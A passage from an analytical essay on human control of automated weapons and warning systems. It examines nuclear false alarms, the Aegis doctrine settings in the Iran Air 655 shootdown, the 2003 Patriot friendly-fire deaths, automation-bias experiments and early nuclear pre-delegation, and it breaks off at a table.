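The detector also raises its own false alarms. Engineers often set the cut-off so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, and then measure how many unfamiliar ones also pass. At a satellite control station that detects 20 missiles on a shift, a detector set this way would on average mark one ordinary launch per shift as unknown. During a war with 300 launches in a day, it would mark 15. Crews would probably learn to dismiss the label, as they would any alarm that is usually wrong.

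Engineers could loosen the cut-off for flagging unfamiliar events, but then more of them would pass as familiar. A separate sensor is a better safeguard because its errors do not come from the same training data. People on duty can also help, though, as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out, they will not normally know how the model reached its conclusion. Petrov knew enough to doubt his computer because he had helped to debug it. An officer using a large learned model might have equally good reasons to doubt it but be much less likely to find them.

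### Do we remember only the successes?

These cases may make human judgement look more reliable than it is, because if an officer had mistaken a false alarm for an attack and nuclear war had followed, there might be nobody left to study the mistake. Russia Matters, a Harvard-based project, quotes General George Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, as crediting the escape from nuclear war to "skill, luck and divine intervention", with the last probably contributing most.

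The number of cases is also too small to prove much. About eight of the alarms described so far were serious, and none led to a launch. If each had carried a 31 per cent chance of a disastrous response, all eight would still have passed safely about 5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, we therefore cannot rule out a risk that high, which any government would find intolerable. The calculation also assumes that people would have survived a disastrous response to record it.

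Human judgement failed elsewhere, and the closest example is the Korean airliner shot down on 1 September 1983, 25 days before Petrov's alarm. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace on autopilot, and Soviet radar operators confused it with an American spy plane they were tracking nearby. Ground controllers tried to identify the aircraft in poor weather. The pilot sent to intercept it reported flashing lights, which raised no alarm on the ground, and he fired when ordered. All 269 people on board died. Human control during the crisis also failed five years later, when the crew of an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner.

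Every nuclear alarm on record was false, so an officer who dismissed all of them would always have been right. A correct dismissal therefore does not show whether an officer used good judgement or habitually disbelieved alarms, and that habit would be disastrous for a state that depended on prompt warning of a real attack. It seems fairer to judge Petrov by his reasons. He knew that the new system was faulty, the reported attack was of an implausible size, and there was no independent confirmation, so his conclusion that the alarm was false would have been sensible even if wrong.

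Petrov told his superiors firmly that the alarm was false, but he was much less sure than he sounded. He later put the odds at 50–50 and told the Sun Journal that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" certain. Like the American officers of June 1980, he apparently had no accepted way to report an alarm as doubtful, and his superiors did not learn how much doubt remained.

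## Aegis doctrine settings and the shooting down of Iran Air 655

Officers dismissed every nuclear alarm described so far before anyone launched a weapon, but naval air defence crews have fired on mistaken reports. Naval air defence also has a well-developed method for building human decisions into a weapon beforehand. USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, carried Aegis, which uses this method.

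### How a crew writes rules into Aegis

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missiles so that the ship can defend itself against aircraft, missiles and other vessels. Its main radar can search, guide missiles and follow more than 100 targets at the same time. The system keeps a "track" for each object it detects, a running record of position, speed and identity. A crew can decide beforehand how Aegis will treat certain tracks by entering a doctrine setting, a rule of the form "if a track looks like this, do that". Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a thesis by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, lists the conditions that a rule can contain:

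- *Geometry*: the track's range, bearing, altitude and position.
- *Movement*: its course and speed, whether it is inbound, and how close it will come to the ship.
- *Identity*: the label it already carries, such as "friend" or "assumed enemy".
- *Transponder reply*: the code an aircraft sends back when Aegis queries it by radio, a procedure known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF).
- *Category*: whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

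The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records several rules active on Vincennes. One labelled an unidentified air track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 nautical miles away, at 55,000 feet or higher, and moving at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another queried once a minute the transponders of tracks more than five miles away. Two others alerted an operator to inbound aircraft at 45 to 55 miles and again at 15 to 30 miles.

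Crews write these rules before a deployment, using what they know about the threats in the region, and should revise them when the ship moves elsewhere. A rule does nothing until someone activates it, so a crew can write it in calm conditions and activate it when the threat appears. By Navy custom, the captain decides whether to use lethal force. Standing orders on Vincennes allowed only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting for him, to release weapons.

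How much Aegis does by itself depends on how the crew runs it. Operators can work through the steps of an engagement by hand. In semi-autonomous use, Aegis detects an object, classifies it and selects a weapon, but a person must decide to fire. In supervised use, it can also fire, while an operator watches and can stop it, which is how the US Army has used its Patriot missiles. In fully autonomous use, nobody intervenes. Montgomery takes these categories from Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*. The US Navy keeps a person in the sequence by using doctrine settings that stop short of firing and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launchers. The switch is analogue, so a badly written rule cannot turn it.

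Montgomery thinks this break could lead to the loss of a ship. She imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea with its launchers switched off and less than five seconds left before supersonic missiles hit. The operators she interviewed still wanted a person to decide, partly on principle and partly because they did not trust Aegis to act alone. They knew that weather and coastal clutter can produce false radar contacts, and they did not fully understand how several doctrine settings interact. This weakens the claim that people control whatever happens under the rules they write, because a crew may understand each rule and still be unable to predict their combined effect.

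### Orders and expectations aboard Vincennes

At 10:17 local time on 3 July 1988, Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Strait of Hormuz, for Dubai. The cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby, after one of them had fired at its helicopter, and entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from Vincennes destroyed the airliner and killed everyone aboard, about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own assessments to his report.

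Orders for the region required crews to identify every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner climbing at 380 knots fell far short of the rule for fast, high targets in the ship's computers, but the written order covered every scheduled flight out of Iran, so an operator applied the label by hand as Iran Air 655 crossed the coast. Crist later directed a correction to the guidance.

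The label alone did not permit anyone to fire. The rules of engagement required positive identification of an aircraft as hostile unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But after an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked USS Stark in 1987, the United States had made clear that captains did not have to be shot at before responding. They could declare an aircraft hostile without consulting superiors if there was no time. A regional order stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." It also described a suicide attack as the most serious threat, most likely from a craft that seemed to behave normally until the last moment, so under this guidance normal flight could not prove that an airliner was harmless.

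The crew had reasons to expect an F-14 fighter. Iran had moved at least one to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and the regional command told Vincennes the next day that this increased the threat to allied aircraft. Intelligence reports had also predicted Iranian action over the 4 July holiday weekend. The command's warning did not cover ships, and there was no record of F-14s dropping bombs, although Iran could have modified them to do so.

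Recent experience also gave the crew reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before 3 July, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But investigators listed ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas for 3 July, whereas F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. The gun battle made an attack more likely, since eleven Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off during fighting with American forces in April. The crew were therefore right to raise their estimate of the danger, but their initial estimate was probably too high.

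The crew's preparation also had gaps. The Navy sent Vincennes to the Gulf at five days' notice, and the cruiser missed two exercises, in California and Hawaii, that ships normally completed first. Fogarty still considered the crew adequately trained. They had done three exercises on the rules of engagement, including one off the Philippines in which they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic. But there they relied mainly on Mode IV, a transponder code that identifies friendly military aircraft. Mode IV could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, because neither would send the code.

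Captain Will Rogers had rearranged his air-defence team on the way to the Gulf so that a trusted officer sat beside him as his adviser. An inexperienced officer took over the adviser's previous post. Crist thought the change in effect removed a second check on the operators' reports, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

Asking anyone about an unknown aircraft was also hard. American ships in the Gulf each had one VHF radio, the type that could reach airliners, and kept it tuned to the international distress frequency. Retuning it could take an hour or more. One standard way to get a pilot's attention was to lock on with fire-control radar, which airliners normally have no equipment to detect. The crew's spoken warnings gave a course, speed and position but did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for.

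### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The F-14 report probably began with the way one console worked. An identification operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The console showed transponder replies only from a set area, which the operator had to move by hand, so it kept showing replies from around the airport as the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals much further than normal, and a reply from a military aircraft on the ground probably reached the ship. The operator then announced an F-14.

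Engineers were able to reconstruct the flight second by second from the ship's data tapes, which conflict with much of what the crew said at the time or remembered afterwards.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III code 6760, which air traffic control had assigned | Mode III code 6675 and a military Mode II code, 1100, that Iranian F-14s used |
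| Altitude | Climbing throughout, from 12,370 feet at the start of the firing minute to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending; several recalled 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Speed | 380 knots at the start of the firing minute, 383 at impact | Increasing, to about 445 knots |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

When the aircraft was 28 miles away, Rogers told the regional commander, who was aboard another ship, that he meant to fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. The rules did not require him to consult a superior. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The consultation added little protection because the commander had no time to verify the identification and relied on the same mistaken report.

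Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because it was not sending out the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. One officer had already stood up and said that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the possibility. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, an operator who kept the team informed about air tracks, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers's adviser passed this on without checking his own display, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

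Rogers turned the firing key when the aircraft was between 10 and 12 miles away. Another operator had asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, but the system had rejected the requests because the air-warfare coordinator kept pressing "engage" without first selecting a missile, which left the authorisation incomplete. The coordinator found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key, and the first missile left 14 seconds later. The delay supports Montgomery's worry about slow human responses, since a supersonic missile could cross several miles in that time. But the sequence also shows that people had to take every step, and that several could have stopped the shooting.

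USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from Vincennes, was receiving much of the same data. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat because of its path, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. Two of his crew took it for an Iranian pilgrimage flight. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it, but it shows that people could have judged the aircraft correctly at the time. The reconstructed timeline contains no message passing this judgement to Vincennes.

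### Did the crew see what they expected?

The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's accounts differed from the tapes. Fogarty drew heavily on their conclusions. He thought the coordinator, after hearing the F-14 report, may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

The idea is plausible but hard to test, and the two specialists arrived after the hearings had ended. Crowe called the misreading of altitude the most puzzling mistake and wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled it with the data. Three other crew members supported the coordinator, but they may not have reached their conclusions independently.

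Fogarty's report offers simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitude. He may also have read the wrong figure from his display. At least one person seems to have remembered a low altitude correctly but placed it at the wrong time. An air controller recalled 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

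The tapes suggest that a reused track number was another possible source of confusion. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then adopted 4131, the number Sides was using. A British warship then reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman under the number 4474, and an operator on Vincennes briefly selected it. That aircraft was about 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks in the data link between the ships, but someone could still have looked up the old number. The evidence is thin, since one matching speed could easily be a coincidence.

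These explanations are compatible. A confused number could have produced the report of a descent, and the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 would explain why the adviser did not check it. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Training might make operators more willing to doubt a first identification, while a better display would make the error harder to commit. Crowe recommended putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and designing the displays to suit rapid decisions.

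### Would correct information have saved the airliner?

The three senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Crowe considered the mistakes less important. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have been an "unidentified assumed hostile" that had left a military airfield and was heading for the ship without answering, and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

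Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but it is also the most serious criticism of the control by design in this case. If he was right, the orders and the deadline left the airliner almost no way to show that it was harmless, except by answering a call that its pilot probably never heard. Fogarty and Crist were probably closer to the truth about the final minute, because the captain of Sides had used similar evidence to reach the opposite conclusion, and Rogers had already held his fire once when a sign of attack was missing. But under all three assessments the broad label was a contributing cause, because the crew needed evidence to clear the aircraft even before they had any evidence against it.

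Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist directed the change to the labelling order without saying who was responsible for it.

### The loss of a Navy fighter in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea as the jet prepared to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another fighter. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to too little training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion between the group's units, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members did not challenge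 a mistake firmly enough.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the full investigation, explains that the IFF system, which should have identified the fighters as American, was also not working. The people on watch did not know this. The link that shared aircraft positions between units had been unreliable for weeks, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

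The carrier's group had bombed Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had fired back with drones and cruise missiles. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook the returning fighters for more missiles. The ship had been with the group for only seven of the previous 45 days and had not taken part in planning the raid. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders recognised the danger too late to call "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire.

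In the 1988 shooting, Aegis had the right data, but key members of the crew did not look at it. In the 2024 shooting, the crew lacked a transponder reply that they should have received, and did not know that its absence was no evidence of the aircraft's identity. Navy officials told reporters that the software problem behind the IFF failure affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. A warning that the IFF system was down, of the kind discussed under configuration control, might have made the crew more cautious even before anyone repaired it.

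The investigators also judged the two captains differently. Fogarty called Rogers prudent for acting on what his team told him. The 2024 investigation found that Gettysburg's captain was wrong to fire given all the information available, that he could have understood and compensated for the failing equipment and weak teamwork, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The captain left the ship a little more than a month after the shooting, but accounts differ on whether the Navy removed him. TWZ writes that he was relieved, while Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* describes an ordinary change of command. The Navy withheld the names and any punishments.

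### What nuclear warning could borrow from Aegis

Several features of doctrine settings would suit nuclear warning. The rules are explicit, so colleagues can read and argue about them before a crisis. Crews can try them in exercises, and a commander can activate a rule for a particular region and threat and switch it off afterwards. A separate physical switch protects against software errors. Recordings let engineers find out later what the system detected and which buttons people pressed.

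Members of an Aegis crew also usually write the rules that the crew uses, while an alarm threshold in a nuclear warning system may come from engineers whom the officers on duty have never met. Aegis operators still told Montgomery that they struggled to understand how their rules interact, and officers who had no part in writing their rules would probably struggle more.

The comparison has three important limits. The first is the weapon's purpose. An Aegis missile destroys objects approaching the ship, much like the hypothetical interceptor that iPRAW thought people could control largely through design. A rule can describe an incoming supersonic missile quite well by its speed, altitude and course, but it cannot describe the intentions of a pilot flying at 380 knots that way. Both shootings described here involved aircraft. The decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons, like the use of iPRAW's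 counterattacking weapon, depends even more on judging intentions.

Aegis crews also get far more practice than nuclear commands do. Over four days in May 1988, Vincennes fired two missiles in training and rehearsed against mock air raids, fast boats and cruise missiles. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the recent fighting around the Red Sea, which exposed faults in the software. A nuclear command can rehearse its procedures as often as it likes, but it has never faced the attack its rules describe.

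The third limit is the harm done by a mistake. Military Times' *Navy releases catastrophic findings involving USS Harry S. Truman* (2025) puts the cost of each lost fighter at about $60 million. Shooting down the airliner was far worse, but the number of people killed was of the same order as the crew of a cruiser. If one approaching aircraft in ten is an attacker, and shooting down a harmless aircraft is as bad as failing to stop an attacker, then under the formula for alarm thresholds a captain should fire when the evidence is more than nine times likelier during an attack than without one. If the mistaken shot is 100 times worse than failing to stop an attacker, the evidence must be more than 900 times likelier.

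A mistaken nuclear launch would kill huge numbers of people and probably bring a real attack in return, whereas a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate after missing a warning. The much higher standard therefore seems right for any rule that could lead towards a launch. A rule that labels a track hostile because of where it began is particularly dangerous, even if a human makes the final decision, because officers would see the label before weighing any other evidence.

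## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 within two weeks, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crews acted on incorrect reports from their system, whereas the crew of Vincennes had misread data that their system recorded correctly.

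### How a Patriot battery decided to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its flight path and other features, including whether it answers an IFF query. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Like Aegis, Patriot can wait for an operator to authorise each shot (semi-automatic mode) or fire unless an operator stops it (automatic mode). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

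One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-complete automation was reasonable for Safeguard, but Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where its own side's aircraft also fly. Early studies he took part in suggested that the software was too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

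That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews relied on the automatic mode because engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for people to control each step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident in it. Although he warned about the risks in a 1992 paper, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training.

In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. About 60 Patriot units were in the field. In 30 days they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, at least eight successfully, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

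### A Tornado returning to Kuwait

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide what to do. They queried the track's IFF, got no answer and fired, in line with their rules of engagement. The missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

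The inquiry found eight contributory factors, most of them the result of decisions made before the Tornado appeared on the screen. Programmers had based the Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the locations of the Patriot batteries into account.

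Both the battery and the Tornado also had identification faults. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted IFF code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery could query Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit would not have displayed. The airmen did not know that they needed to follow the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF. The inquiry thought the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have disabled both modes.

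The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. If one sortie in 100 had failed to answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, or about 45 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Silence was therefore weak evidence of an enemy, but the criteria counted it towards identifying one.

If the crew had held their fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. By iPRAW's standard, they could intervene but had very little understanding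 of the situation.

### An order to get ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. They left it in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3 missile, which switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed target and detected an F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

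Commanders had added the standby rule to give people more control, but under it an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The Defense Science Board is more cautious than Hawley about the details, noting that there was often too little data to establish exactly what failed.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and reflected hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to do. It would have punished someone on duty for a mistake that other people's choices about modes, procedures and training had made easy. In Britain, Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause.

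### Trained to trust the system

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of work. An operator who mostly watches an automated system loses practice in running it, and is slower to notice problems and take over. Automation often increases the training an operator needs, because the operator has to understand how the software reaches its conclusions.

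The Army's inquiry criticised crew training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews qualified by carrying out procedures correctly and had too little practice with difficult cases in which the system might be wrong. The British inquiry also found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had learned to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American air and missile defences had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", but nobody had defined it clearly, and in his experience officials thought it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Patriot's designers had given the operator the power to stop an engagement, but the Army's training and default settings left that person with little reason to do so and little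 knowledge of when to do it. An operator's presence is therefore poor evidence of human control in the moment.

Noel Sharkey, the chair of ICRAC, takes a stricter view in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, rejecting any weapon that attacks unless a person vetoes it within a short time. He argues that the time pressure makes people accept what the computer suggests, and he cites the Patriot shootings as an example. His explanation fits the F/A-18 less well, since the director apparently did not realise there was anything to veto. It is also uncertain whether it fits the Tornado. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests they approved the shot rather than merely failing to stop it. They also had almost no evidence that contradicted the computer's suggestion.

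### When people defer to a machine

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated systems "automation bias". The opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, is "algorithm aversion". Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite the Patriot shootings as a reason to study the problem and report an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

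Participants used certain features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each judged ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. A supposed team member then gave advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. This made eight conditions, plus a ninth with no advice.

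Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. They changed more often when the task was hard or the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and less often if they had done well during practice. Their background in AI also mattered, but the relationship was not linear. The table shows the estimated chance that someone would change an answer after advice from an AI.

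| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, at a middling level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as hearing about AI from friends or the news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, tested by two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of programming and of using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If they are right, a short introduction to an automated weapon could make its operators trust it more than they would with no introduction.

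The experiment is weaker evidence about air defence crews than its subject suggests. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. No lives were at stake, and the researchers could not randomly assign participants' backgrounds in AI.

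Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the comparison group changed 23 per cent. The paper also gives lower figures of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but on either measure the cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often. On the lower measure, the cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent) as when it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

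This looks like the judgement Hawley wanted Patriot crews to develop, which was to trust a system according to the evidence for it. But the cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent, so they needed advice less. The two surveys were three years apart, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training made the difference. They also cite research showing that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Patriot's success against real missiles may therefore have made its mistakes harder to catch.

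Distrust would not have been a safe remedy either. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes shooting as an example of algorithm aversion. The crew did act against correct data, but the paper is wrong to claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

### Better settings or more discretion?

One reply to Hawley's account is that the Army needed better settings and training, not crews with more discretion. The Tornado case supports this, because narrower criteria, loaded codes, a safer route or a cockpit warning could each have prevented the shooting or made it less likely, without requiring anyone to recognise within a minute that a symbol was false. The F/A-18 case supports it even more strongly, since the extra human step triggered the launch. Montgomery argues more broadly that policymakers who insist on human judgement assume that there will be time for it and that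 people judge better than machines. Hawley himself accepts that a crew facing a mass of ballistic missiles would need a high level of automation, and that operators who interfered too much could be overwhelmed.

The Defense Science Board nevertheless called for more operator control. It judged that crews were using largely automatic procedures, suited to heavy missile attacks, in skies with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. But it said more control would require new software, displays and training, so its proposal overlaps a good deal with the reply.

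The reply seems right about the last minute before firing, when discretion is of little use without information, but it is less convincing about the days before. A setting suits only the conditions that someone expected, so people have to notice when conditions are different. Commanders in Kuwait had a much better chance of noticing than a crew looking at a symbol on a screen. They could have asked whether criteria written to cover missiles worldwide suited a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly.

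After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that war. The ban prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain permission. Hawley attributes the ban's lack of harm to luck, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at defended areas.

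The Army also changed its training to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it added scenarios like those of 2003. But Hawley reports that by 2017 the training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other posts before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

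More recent friendly-fire cases do not clearly show whether the changes worked. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran, and all six aircrew survived. The US Central Command statement quoted in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* does not name the weapon. Kuwait has Patriot batteries and several other air defence systems, according to *Το «κακό συνήθειο» με τις καταρρίψεις από φίλια πυρά* (2026), from the Greek news site Newsbomb. The same article reports that people have blamed friendly fire for the loss of several Ukrainian F-16s, but that official investigations had not confirmed this.

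## Firing authority delegated in advance, from nuclear air defence to Golden Dome

After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force withdrew the units' permission to fire on their own. In the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, American presidents gave lower commanders permission in advance to fire nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called pre-delegation. The permission was for emergencies that left no time to ask the president, or no president to ask.

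### Nuclear rockets against bombers

In the mid-1950s the United States feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers, but its anti-aircraft weapons were too inaccurate to stop fast, high-flying aircraft reliably. A nuclear warhead could destroy its target even if it missed by a wide margin. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) presents research by the historian Christopher Bright, who found that air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961.

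A panel of outside experts under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised President Eisenhower in February 1955 to give the forces "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". Crews needed to hit bombers far from their targets, and asking permission might take too long. The panel also expected little harm on the ground, since all the air-defence weapons together would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb. Eisenhower signed the authorisation in April 1956. It covered American territory and the coastal zones in which aircraft had to identify themselves, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a White House staff paper.

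The permission was supposed to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who ran the air-defence command, described it to a news magazine in 1957. He said he needed nobody's approval to fire if a hostile aircraft entered the system, though he would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air defences around Florida to use only conventional explosives unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. General John Gerhart, NORAD's commander, asked whether this overrode his standing authority to use nuclear weapons, and added that in most places the units with Nike-Hercules, the Army's main anti-aircraft missile, had no conventional warheads. The Chiefs held to their order. Their staff then found that Gerhart was largely right, because only 34 sites had any conventional warheads, with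 two each. The battalion on its way to Miami did carry them on all 72 of its missiles. Leaders could therefore tighten the firing rule within a day, but extending it nationwide would have left most batteries with almost nothing to fire because of the weapons bought years earlier.

### When nobody can reach the president

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation, which also covered a nuclear attack on the United States and major attacks on American forces abroad. Officials then spent more than two years writing the instructions for individual commanders, which he approved in late 1959. The declassified papers edited by Burr (2001) show Eisenhower tightening the wording draft by draft. In June 1958 he remarked that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the text. That December he objected to letting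 these commanders delegate the authority further without his approval.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* explains that the head of Strategic Air Command had firing authority in advance because an attack might cut communications. He could use it only if time and circumstances clearly ruled out a decision by the president or a successor, and it would lapse as soon as he could reach either of them.

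President Kennedy kept the instructions in force, and Johnson approved an updated version, code-named Furtherance, in March 1964. Six months later his national security adviser summarised it for him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (Bundy, 1964), which listed four emergencies.

| Emergency | Could a commander fire without reaching the president? | Permitted targets |
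|---|---|---|
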